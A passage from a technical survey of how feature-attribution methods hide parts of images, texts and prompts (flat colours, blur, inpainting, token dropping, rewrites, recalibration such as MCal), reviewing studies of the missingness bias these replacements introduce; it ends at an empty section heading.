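Hiding part of a photograph also requires a replacement, but users can't draw it from real records that match the kept features. A standard 224×224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and no other photograph will match half of them. Users instead fill the gap with a flat colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the original or new content from a generative model. Some models also let them leave the gap empty. An ideal replacement would remove all the evidence in the hidden region without adding any, and each option falls short in a different way.

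### Flat colours

Covering a region with grey or black is repeatable, takes little computation and works with any image model. The usual grey is the average colour of the training photographs, which standard preprocessing turns into zero. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that the intuition that zero is neutral comes from simple models. It need not hold for a network that adds constants to its inputs, or when the user covers only part of an image.

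They tested the effect mainly on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small filters across it. In 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, they blacked out more and more squares of 16×16 pixels and recorded the predicted classes. Losing information should make a classifier less accurate, but it should not push the errors towards particular classes. The ResNet's predictions nevertheless shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the photograph.

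"Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture with black squares scattered over it, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model recognised a flatworm. Replacing black with the average colour or random colours made little difference. The researchers saw the same effect in four other convolutional networks and with irregularly shaped regions, though very large squares reduced it. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that grey was less harmful than black. They also found that hiding random squares did more damage than hiding the most relevant parts first, which suggests that the scattered pattern itself misleads the model.

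Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, had already seen this bias inside LIME. They made 100,000 altered inputs by greying out parts of 200 photographs, and the top label for about a fifth of these inputs was jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). For one photograph, their classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Greying out part of the car lowered it to 0.391, while greying out only the background lowered it to 0.003. Taken at face value, these results mean that the background matters more than the car.

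Jain and colleagues then measured how this affects LIME's explanations. They explained the ResNet's predictions using eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum, and ran the model on 1,000 altered inputs per explanation. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the sets of top-scoring squares and found that they agreed little more than random sets would. Two random sets of 20 squares out of 196 have about two squares in common, so an analyst who uses black and another who uses white would point to largely different parts of the same photograph.

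Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, because 1,000 runs are not many for estimating 196 coefficients. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's heat maps changed with the random seed even when the colour stayed the same. But the two causes are connected, because if nearly every altered input gets a probability close to zero no matter which part of the image it hides, the surrogate has little to fit except noise.

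Training on masked images reduces the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the squares blacked out at random, masking changed its predictions much less. But explanations of the retrained network may not apply to the original. (Some researchers retrain models specifically to test explanations.) Balasubramanian and Feizi report a similar improvement from adding grey patches to the usual random distortions of training images, but argue that this does not stop a model from relying on the shape of the mask.

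When the user hides a whole object by following its outline, the shape of the hole can still indicate what was there. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole with grey. A classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the original birds still got 13.3% right. It may have relied on the shape of the hole, the surroundings, or both.

### Soft edges

Part of the problem may come from the borders of the patches, where the abrupt change from photograph to flat colour activates filters that respond to edges. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanations), a relative of LIME, fades the colour in gradually. It draws a random 7×7 grid of zeros and ones and enlarges it into a mask the size of the image, with values that change smoothly between neighbouring cells. Multiplying the preprocessed image by this mask fades some regions towards the average colour. A cell's score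 is the model's average output when that cell is visible, and a pixel between two cells gets a blend of their scores.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested which components of such methods matter. They ran more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks. They graded each heat map by covering the image in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and subtracting the network's average output in the second run from its average in the first. With thousands of randomly drawn altered inputs, the formulas of LIME, SHAP, RISE and an older method all scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. Hiding one region at a time scored 13.3% with every formula. How they divided the image, and whether they blended scores between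 pixels, also mattered more than the formula.

With only 50 random altered inputs, the formula did matter, as LIME and SHAP fell to 6.8% while RISE kept 16.0%. The study also does not establish whether soft edges make an altered input more familiar to the model. Every combination used softened masks, so the benefit it found comes from blending the scores. Soft edges also hide less than hard ones, because a half-faded pixel still carries information.

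### Noise

Another way to hide part of an image is to replace each hidden pixel with an independent random value, or noise. The user doesn't have to choose a colour, and the noise thoroughly destroys the hidden content. When Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird with noise, their classifier was right only 4.4% of the time, the lowest figure for any filling they tried.

That figure can't show that noise is the best replacement, because the noise may also have disrupted the model. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and independent noise breaks that pattern throughout the region. When Jain and colleagues gave each hidden pixel its own random colour, the missingness bias remained.

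### Blur and the "meaningful perturbation"

Most of the heat maps that Fong and Vedaldi criticised as heuristic in 2017 came from methods that send a signal backwards through the network, from the class score to the pixels. Each method has its own rules for passing the signal through the layers. The plain gradient has a clear definition, but for a linear model f(x) = w·x + b it equals w for every image, so it cannot show what mattered in a particular one. Occlusion also has a clear meaning, but it tests fixed regions one at a time.

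They proposed treating an explanation as a prediction of how the model responds to a stated change, which anyone can check by making the change. Their method looks for the smallest part of an image whose deletion destroys the class score. A mask m gives every pixel a value from 0 (delete) to 1 (keep). With a flat colour or noise r as the replacement, each pixel becomes

m · x + (1 − m) · r.

With blur, a lower m means a wider blur, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The method then searches for the mask that minimises

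λ · Σ (1 − m) + f(altered input).

The first term penalises large deletions, and the second is the score of the class being explained. The search follows the gradient of the model's output for 300 steps, so unlike occlusion, it needs access to the model's internals.

Minimising this expression directly goes wrong, because the search can lower the score by adding strange patterns instead of hiding relevant parts of the image. In one example it drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp marks to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. To make such artefacts less likely, Fong and Vedaldi shifted the image by a few random pixels at each step, penalised abrupt changes in the mask, and optimised a coarse 28×28 mask that they then enlarged.

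The results are easy to test. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. The training pictures of that class apparently contained more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, a rival method highlighted the rear bumper, but hiding the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850.

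Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur because it resembles poor focus, and they wanted deletions to look like natural or plausible imaging effects. Their other reason was that flat colours and noise can form sharp contrasts, which make it easier for the search to find a misleading pattern.

Blur is common in photographs, but usually in the background behind a sharp subject, so blurring the subject produces an unusual image. Jain and colleagues repeated their masking experiment with blur of the same strength and found that the ResNet was still biased, though less than with flat colours. The bias may have been smaller because the blurred squares look more natural, or because they still show what was there.

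There is good evidence that blurring an object does not fully hide it from a classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen's classifier recognised 26.4% of the birds when they were blurred, twice as many as when they were covered in grey. When they blurred 2,000 photographs completely, a classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32. If a photograph scores 0.90 when sharp and 0.32 when fully blurred, Shapley scores with blur as the baseline will add up to 0.58, giving no credit to the evidence in the colours and coarse shapes that remain after blurring. Blur is therefore suitable for testing which fine details a model needs, but not which parts of the image it uses at all.

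### Painting in new content

A generative model can fill the hidden part of an image with something that fits the surroundings. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) applies conditional removal to pixels by sampling the fills from an inpainter, a model that completes images.

Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the inpainter repaints everything else. It takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. To compare fillings, they replaced random pixels in 1,000 photographs and checked how much probability a ResNet still gave to the correct class. Two neural inpainters did much better than the average colour, blur or noise, which shows that the inpainters' fills look natural to the classifier. But the test rewards restoring what was there, which an inpainter shouldn't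 do when the aim is to remove evidence.

Balasubramanian and Feizi make this objection with the example of a dog whose snout is hidden. The most plausible way to complete the image is to draw the snout again. Suppose a model recognises dogs by the snout alone, giving "dog" a probability of 0.95 if there is a snout and 0.15 if there isn't. If the inpainter draws a snout in nine out of ten fills, the average output with the snout hidden is 0.87. The snout then scores 0.08, although the model depends on it completely. Like other conditional scores, this one measures how much information the snout adds to the rest of the dog, not whether the model uses it.

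Inpainting can also restore an image incompletely and add odd details. When the inpainter that both teams used was given only a bird and had to fill in the rest, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore object to FIDO's search, which keeps the object and repaints its surroundings. They prefer to repaint the object, so that the inpainter only has to extend the background. Chang and colleagues had rejected that kind of search because it produced more artefacts, since there are many ways to push an image towards one of 999 other classes, including some unrelated to the object. Because both problems are real, users of either search should check the fills before trusting the scores.

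Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainter in occlusion, LIME and a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method. The clearest benefit was that covering areas outside the object had less effect, changing the class probability by 0.04 on average with an inpainted patch, compared with 0.09 with a grey one. Heat maps also matched human-drawn boxes around the object slightly better, with the error falling from 41.9% to 39.0% for occlusion and from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME. However, FIDO did worse on a similar test with an inpainter than with blur (57.0% against 51.6%). Chang and colleagues reply that FIDO's maps mark small, informative areas, including context such as the net around a fish. Their reply is reasonable, since a box around the object is the wrong answer whenever the model relies on something else.

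One way to prevent restoration is to tell the generator what to paint. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that replace lesions with healthy tissue, which is a specific alternative rather than just a plausible completion. The paper also says that inpainted images remain in-distribution, but the beaks in the background show that this depends on the generator and the task.

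*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the regions that an explanation marks as important, prompting it with the name of the class that the classifier ranked second. It then checks whether the prediction changes to that class. The test therefore makes the regions look like the second-ranked class instead of removing them. It works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, and when the repainted area exceeds half of the image, the generator often just adds a new object.

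Newer generators still need checking. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) uses the generator Nano Banana 2 to remove objects from scenes and compare how people and vision-language models describe them. It identifies two risks: the fill reflects the generator's own tendencies, and the generator may change things outside the region it was meant to edit. The gap between people and models persisted when the whole study was repeated with a differently built inpainter. This supports the overall result, but anyone explaining a single image has to compare inpainters on that image. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask removes stray edits but may leave a visible seam.

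### Leaving the patch out

A vision transformer lets the user hide a region of an image without replacing its pixels. The model cuts the image into squares, usually 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the user can delete the tokens for the hidden squares and run the model on the rest.

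Jain and colleagues dropped tokens from ViT-S, a transformer slightly smaller than ResNet-50. Its predictions stayed spread over many classes, and it often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the image. When the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Retraining ViT-S with half its tokens missing barely changed these results, so the model seems to handle missing tokens without being trained to. Dropping tokens accounted for only part of the improvement, because ViT-S was also much less biased than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out squares of the image instead.

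When the researchers dropped tokens, LIME's explanations of ViT-S were necessarily the same for all eight colours, because no colour was involved. In a second, more informative test, they removed the k squares that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For each model, they compared its own LIME explanation, one from the same architecture with a different seed, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking.

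For ViT-S, its own explanation changed the most predictions and the other seed's came second, while the ResNet's and the random ranking changed few. For the ResNet, all four performed about equally, because the test blacked out squares and almost any black squares changed the ResNet's prediction. The result therefore doesn't show that the ResNet's explanations were worthless. After retraining with masks, the ResNet's own explanation performed best. Fong and Vedaldi's method also did no better than random on the original ResNet, but Jain and colleagues used black instead of blur for this comparison, so the result is little evidence about blur.

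Dropping tokens requires changing how the model runs, so it cannot be used on a model that is available only as an online service. It can hide only whole squares, so hiding an irregular region also hides some of the image around it. It also does not suit Fong and Vedaldi's search, which needs pixels to fade gradually. And because the remaining tokens keep their positions, those positions could in principle still reveal the shape of the hidden region to the model.

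For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a counterpart called layer masking. At each layer, it fills a narrow strip inside the hidden region with averages of the neighbouring visible values, which avoids creating a sharp edge. It also passes a map of the hidden region forward so that later layers can ignore that region. With layer masking, a ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet when small squares covered half of an image. Transformers were still more robust, and layer masking requires access to the model's internals.

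### Whether the bias persists in current models

The crossword result comes from networks that Jain and colleagues trained with only random crops and horizontal flips. Models whose training included patches or gaps should be less affected, as the retraining experiments show. But the problem has not disappeared. Cohen and colleagues show examples from a ResNet and a vision transformer in which deleting, blurring or averaging random pixels changes the prediction while most of the content remains visible. In 2026, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* still treats the bias as a practical problem, and addresses it by correcting the model's outputs instead of the images.

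*DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It examined 72 classifiers, including newer designs such as ConvNeXt and Swin, using pairs of images with the same object on different backgrounds. The study revealed both images in stages and recorded how far apart the model's outputs were at each stage. One procedure gradually sharpened a blurred image, and the other uncovered the image region by region.

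Although the complete images were identical in both procedures, revealing them by region increased the average difference about 1.8 times. Differences that agreed with the final one hardly changed, but those for pairs that the model treated almost alike once the images were complete grew more than fourfold. The two procedures ranked the 72 models by total response in nearly unrelated orders, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background. You cautions that these passing reactions can have causes other than unrealistic inputs, such as uncertainty near a decision boundary. Even so, the method of hiding an image clearly affects the measurements.

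None of these studies repeats Jain and colleagues' experiment on the large multimodal models of 2026, so it is still unknown how susceptible those models are to grey squares. Anyone who can run such a model as a classifier can find out with a small test: hiding random, unimportant squares in a few hundred images and counting how often the model predicts each label before and after. If a few labels come to dominate the predictions, the replacement is adding evidence of its own, which will affect the scores.

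## Removing words from a text

A user can delete a word from a text and close the gap, which is mostly not possible with images. But the surrounding words may depend on the deleted word for their grammar or meaning. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, discuss a film review containing the words "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". The table shows five ways to hide "stepping" from a classifier. The classifier reads the text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding.

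| Method | What happens to the text |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The classifier reads "a good stone for director Sprecher", and every later word moves up one place. |
| Mask token | A special symbol for a missing word takes the place of "stepping". |
| Zero embedding | The sentence keeps its length, but zeros replace the embedding of "stepping". |
| Attention mask | "Stepping" stays in its place, but the calculations for the other words ignore it. |
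| Substitutes from a language model | Plausible words such as "rolling" or "casting" take its place, and the user averages the outputs. |

In the phrase "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", deleting "stepping" leaves the clause grammatical, but "stone" no longer means a help to someone's career. Deleting "stone" leaves the ungrammatical "a good stepping for director Sprecher". In both cases, the change in the model's output reflects both the loss of one word and the damage to its neighbour.

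### Confidence in nonsense

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) gave an early warning about deletion in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. If importance scores work as people expect, the remaining words should justify the prediction.

The shortened texts often made no sense. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened texts averaged about two words. People's scores on the questions about paragraphs fell from 80.6 to 31.7 when they saw the shortened versions. They found these about as meaningful as questions shortened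 at random.

In another example, a paragraph named the practice grounds of two football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. "Broncos" was the first word removed from the question. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model still gave the Broncos' ground. Feng and colleagues attribute this fault to the model rather than the explanation, because a low score for "Broncos" correctly shows that the model makes little use of the word. But deleting each word on its own can miss such a fault if it appears only after several words have been deleted.

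As a remedy, they trained the models further to be uncertain on the shortened inputs. The questions about paragraphs then kept about five words on average, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not suffer. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. All of these models predate the transformers that now dominate language processing, so the experiment is weak evidence about how often current models behave this way.

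### Averaging over plausible words

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, worried about the opposite error. Neural networks tend to lose confidence on unfamiliar inputs, which can make an unimportant token look important. Their classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol, which normally fills out short texts, lowered the probability to 0.890. (They called this replacement "zero" because padding is token number zero in the vocabulary. It is not the same as a zero embedding.)

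Their alternative, input marginalisation, applies conditional removal to words. It uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to estimate how likely each word w is to appear in the gap. The probability of a class without the original word is then

p(class | rest) = Σ p(w | rest) · p(class | rest with w in the gap).

To score a word, the method replaces it with words BERT predicts and averages the classifier's outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities. The score is the difference between the log odds of the original probability and the log odds of this average. In one example, BERT gives "not" a probability of 0.002 as a replacement for a comma. The classifier's output with "not" is only 0.457, but "not" is so unlikely there that it lowers the average by only about 0.001. In 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with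 0.175 when padding replaced them.

Pham and colleagues found that this method gives near-zero scores to words that BERT can easily predict, however much a classifier depends on them. When they hid "stepping" in the film review, BERT gave "stepping" itself a probability of 0.979, so the average was almost the same as the original output. Scores for such words stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer. The problem is common, since BERT's top guess was the missing word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset. An image inpainter that redraws a hidden snout causes the same problem.

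Pham and colleagues also questioned the main evidence for input marginalisation. Kim and colleagues had graded explanations by replacing the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions, which favours a method that uses BERT to compute the scores. When Pham and colleagues deleted the top-scoring words instead, simple deletion did best and input marginalisation worst. On four other tests, including agreement with words that people had highlighted, they found no evidence that input marginalisation was better than deletion.

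One reason may be that deleting a single word has little effect on the classifiers' accuracy. Doing so lowered it by 1 to 5 points, while LIME's altered inputs, which lack about half their words, lowered it by 16 to 26. Filling the gaps in those inputs with words suggested by BERT slightly improved LIME's explanations on tests that remove the top-scoring words and retrain the classifier, but the explanations did not better match the words people highlighted.

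### Comparing the five methods

Hase and colleagues compared all five methods in the table. They trained ten BERT classifiers and ten classifiers based on RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on each of two datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews to label as positive or negative. SNLI contains pairs of sentences to label by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how far accuracy fell.

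Attention masks and mask tokens did the least damage. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 points for RoBERTa. For BERT on SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens. Averaging over a language model's substitutes, the method designed to produce realistic text, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

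The success of mask tokens is surprising, because Kim and colleagues had excluded them from their tests as obviously unfamiliar to a classifier. Mask tokens may work because BERT and RoBERTa learned from large amounts of masked text before they were turned into classifiers. Models that learn by predicting the next word don't have that advantage. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report in *ICE* that masking makes such models produce degenerate outputs, so they instead deleted words or replaced them with random words from other texts.

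Their results show that the choice between deleting and replacing words still matters for these models. They kept the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest, hid the rest, and checked whether this preserved the prediction better than keeping the same number of random words. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, one explanation method beat random words 86.4% of the time when the hidden words were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when they were replaced with words from other texts. On long film reviews, it did better with replacement (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Basu and Chakraborty present their filler as a more realistic alternative to deletion, but it turns one review into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not normal English.

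Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of realism, and Hase and colleagues call it a proxy. When every method hides the same words, the remaining words carry the same evidence, but the replacements can add their own. If a negative review becomes "The plot is ___ and the acting is ___", a language model may write "good" in both gaps, producing a natural sentence that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's low accuracy on substitutes therefore doesn't prove that they look less realistic than mask tokens.

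The result does suggest a problem with BERT's replacement words. The average is a conditional expectation, so it should be the best possible prediction from the remaining words if both models' probabilities are correct. BERT's training hides only a small part of each text, and Kim and colleagues stopped their test at 20% of the tokens because replacing too many could make BERT's suggestions worse. With 50% or 80% of a sentence missing, the suggestions are probably poor.

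### Training on altered inputs

So that altered inputs would resemble the training data, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. In a comparison using BERT on SNLI, this improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacement methods. They left language-model substitutes out of the comparison because training with them would have taken too much computation. Across six datasets, the extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points.

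Some of the improvement may come from learning to guess. A model trained on thousands of fragments with their original labels learns which label usually goes with each fragment, even if a person could infer very little from it. Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be uncertain about fragments. Each kind of training shapes how the model responds to missing words, and that response affects every score.

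If the developer deploys the retrained model, explanations of it describe the model in use, as Hase and colleagues intend. But as with retrained image classifiers, those explanations may not hold for the original model, whose past decisions someone may still have to explain. Basu and Chakraborty argue similarly that an audit of a deployed system should leave the model unchanged.

### Fluent rewrites

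Fluent replacements could help LIME most, because it removes so many words at once. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write them. For each pattern of switches, the language model writes one text, in which it must keep the switched-on words unchanged and fill the gaps. An earlier method, LLiMe, let a language model paraphrase the text freely, but this changes so much at once that no one can tell which change affected the output.

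LIME-LLM uses a language model to make 20 rewrites of each text. Half are neutral rewrites, which are meant to preserve the classifier's label, and half are boundary rewrites, which are meant to change it. If a review calls a film "terrible", a neutral rewrite might say "poor" and a boundary rewrite "great". The classifier then processes all the rewrites, and the remaining steps are the same as in LIME.

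Mihaila and colleagues checked the scores against the words that people considered important, using 50 correctly classified texts from each of three datasets. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the chance that an important word scores higher than an unimportant one, so random scores would give 0.5.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | LIME-LLM | Gain over LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.681 | 34% |
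| HateXplain (hateful or offensive posts) | 0.336 | 0.521 | 0.627 | 87% |
| CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) | 0.255 | 0.544 | 0.598 | 135% |

The two largest percentages are misleading because LIME's scores on those datasets are far below chance. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.664 on HateXplain and 0.745 on CoLA, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. If broken sentences gave LIME no signal on CoLA, as Mihaila and colleagues suggest, it would score about 0.5. Its actual score of 0.255 suggests a systematic cause, such as an effect of deletion on ungrammatical sentences or a mistake in handling the sign of the scores in the comparison. The improvement over SHAP, between 0.05 and 0.15, is a better measure of what the rewrites contribute.

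The ground truth also has problems. For HateXplain, it came from the dataset's human annotators. For the other two datasets, according to the main text, two people labelled the words independently, but according to an appendix, they verified labels that a language model had generated. People who check suggested labels may accept some that they would not have chosen themselves. An earlier Claude model proved best at labelling, and a newer Claude wrote the rewrites, so the two could tend to treat the same words as important. Results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash are some evidence against this worry, since its rewrites did equally well on SST-2 and better on HateXplain, though worse on CoLA.

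An explanation that matches human highlights may not be faithful to the model, even if the highlights are perfect, because people mark the words that justify a label to them and a classifier may reach the same label from other words. In tests on three language models, Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between an explanation's overlap with human highlights and how well its top-ranked words preserved the prediction. They used about 400 examples per model, too few to rule out a weak correlation.

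The rewriting model can also add its own bias. Suppose a review calls a film "slow" and "awful", and replacing either word with its opposite would change the classifier's output equally. If the rewriting model changes "slow" to "sluggish" but "awful" to "wonderful", the linear fit will assign most of the weight to "awful", because it uses only whether a word changed, not what replaced it. LIME-LLM makes this more likely because its boundary rewrites tend to hide words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Mihaila and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model may introduce stylistic or demographic biases, and they found similar but not identical results with three models.

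A rewrite may also fail to change the label. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that language models wrote natural-sounding alternatives that often left a BERT classifier's output unchanged. LIME-LLM uses the classifier's actual output for each rewrite, so such failures do not corrupt its fit, but they make the boundary rewrites less informative. This loss matters because there are only 20 rewrites. Sentences in SST-2 average about 20 tokens, so a linear model with one coefficient per token could fit almost any set of 20 outputs.

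### Removing parts of a prompt

Users of large language models often want to know which part of a long prompt led to an answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME to this question by treating each sentence of the supplied documents as a feature. It repeatedly deletes a random half of the sentences, measures the probability that the model would still write the same answer, and fits a linear surrogate to the log odds. Because the fit favours explanations that use only a few sentences, 32 altered prompts were enough to explain an answer based on 98 sentences. When a document contained a planted malicious instruction, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

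Deleting whole sentences usually leaves the others grammatical, but it can still change their meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that places John in Boston and Charlie in New York, then adds "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John instead.

Repetition causes a different problem. When two sentences state the same fact, both can score zero if the user removes one at a time, as can duplicate columns in a table. Random deletion sometimes removes both and can give each some credit, but a linear surrogate cannot represent that the answer needs only one of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on altered prompts that were not used to fit it.

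A sentence can also score close to zero because the model had already learned the fact in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by training three Llama and Qwen models on cybersecurity documents and comparing the scores of passages before and after. The rankings from four attribution methods agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were also little better than guessing for identifying whether a passage came from the training documents. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

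Whether this is a failure of the methods, as Trinh and colleagues consider it, depends on what the scores are for. If the model would have given the same answer without a passage, a low score is an accurate measure of the passage's effect on the answer. The same score is misleading for someone looking for the evidence that supports the answer, because deleting text from a prompt does not remove what the model learned in training. A relevant passage can therefore get a low score.

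If a service returns only text, not probabilities, the user can sample several answers and count how many change, as in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026). One of its prompts asks how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle, given how fast they work. All five samples gave the correct answer, 1. After the researchers removed the size of the puzzle and the working speeds, four of five samples still answered 1. As with Tesla's question, the answer mostly stayed the same, so the measured effect of the numbers is only 0.2, although nobody could solve the problem without them.

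Other recent methods try to avoid deleting words. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to edit a whole concept, such as a patient's mental state in a medical question, so that the altered prompt remains realistic. *Noiser* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings but keeps it small enough to preserve the original prediction. Like blurring an image, such small noise may leave much of the original information in place.

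Deleting words from a prompt can understate their influence if the model has already repeated the information in its answer. Suppose a document gives a man's year of birth, and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." To explain the second sentence, ContextCite deletes parts of the document but leaves the first sentence of the answer in place. The model can still calculate the age from that sentence, so the document may appear to have had no influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by also measuring how each generated token depends on earlier ones and adding up the influence along every path back to the prompt. The problem is greatest for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because the reasoning may repeat everything relevant in the prompt.

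## Recalibrating a model's outputs on altered inputs

A user who has no good replacement for missing features and can't retrain the model can still correct its outputs. The altered inputs stay just as unrealistic, but a small formula adjusts the model's outputs before LIME or SHAP turns them into scores. Two methods, ReCalX (2025) and MCal (2026), fit such a formula in advance on the kind of altered inputs the explanation will use. ReCalX is meant to make the model's probabilities match how often it is right, while MCal is meant to restore the classes the model would predict on the complete inputs.

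### Measuring the shift in predicted classes

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, which introduced MCal in March 2026, gives an example from brain scans. A vision transformer found the tumour in a complete scan, but predicted "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Jain and colleagues, who discovered this bias in image classifiers, had compared the frequencies of predicted classes before and after masking. MCal's developers reduce that comparison to one number, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

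missingness bias = Σ q(k) · ln( q(k) / p(k) ).

Here p(k) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class k, q(k) is the share of altered inputs that it assigns to class k, and the sum runs over the classes. The result is zero only if the two sets of frequencies match. Suppose a model labels half of the clean scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but labels 90% of the altered scans "healthy". The bias is then

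0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

Because the measure pools all inputs, it can miss serious errors. If masking swapped every "healthy" and "tumour" prediction, a 50/50 split would stay 50/50 and the bias would be zero. The measure can also be above zero when nothing is wrong. If 60% of scans are healthy and a black patch covers the whole image, the best guess is always "healthy", but a model that makes this guess has a bias of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats.

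### MCal's correction

MCal leaves the model unchanged and works on its logits, the raw class scores that the model converts into probabilities. The user takes four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and record the class it predicts for each.
2. Hide a random selection of features in each input, run the model again and record the logits z.
3. Fit a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected logits, Wz + b, predict the class from step 1.
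4. During the explanation, apply this correction to the logits of every altered input.

For example, suppose black patches always add 2 to the logit for "healthy". A scan in which "tumour" led by 1.5 will then be classified as "healthy" by a margin of 0.5. A vector b that subtracts 2 from the "healthy" logit restores the original lead. The matrix W allows more complicated corrections, in which each corrected logit can depend on all the uncorrected ones.

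To fit W and b, MCal minimises the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the recorded class. For one altered input with recorded class c, it equals

ln( Σ exp(r_k) ) − r_c, where r = Wz + b.

The model is frozen, so z is a fixed list of numbers and each r_k is a linear function of W and b. The first term is a convex function of the r's, and subtracting a linear term or averaging over many inputs keeps the whole expression convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse one. In one set of timed runs on different amounts of data, fitting took at most five seconds.

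The guarantee covers only the best affine map for this loss, which is not the same as the missingness bias. Gradient methods can't minimise the bias directly because it depends on which class scores highest, and the top class changes in jumps.

The bias also varies with the share of features hidden, so MCal's developers recommend fitting a separate map for each of several shares. They fitted 16 maps for images, from 0/16 to 15/16 of the patches hidden, and ten for texts and tables. When computing an explanation, the user applies the map whose share is closest to that of the altered input.

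The map for a rate of zero has a flaw that the developers don't discuss. On a complete input, the recorded class is always the one with the highest logit, so multiplying all the logits by a larger number always lowers the loss. There is therefore no best solution, and the corrected probabilities move towards 0 and 1 until training stops. The sum of the SHAP scores depends on the output on the complete input, so a user may prefer to leave that output uncorrected.

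### Tests on scans, exam questions and patient records

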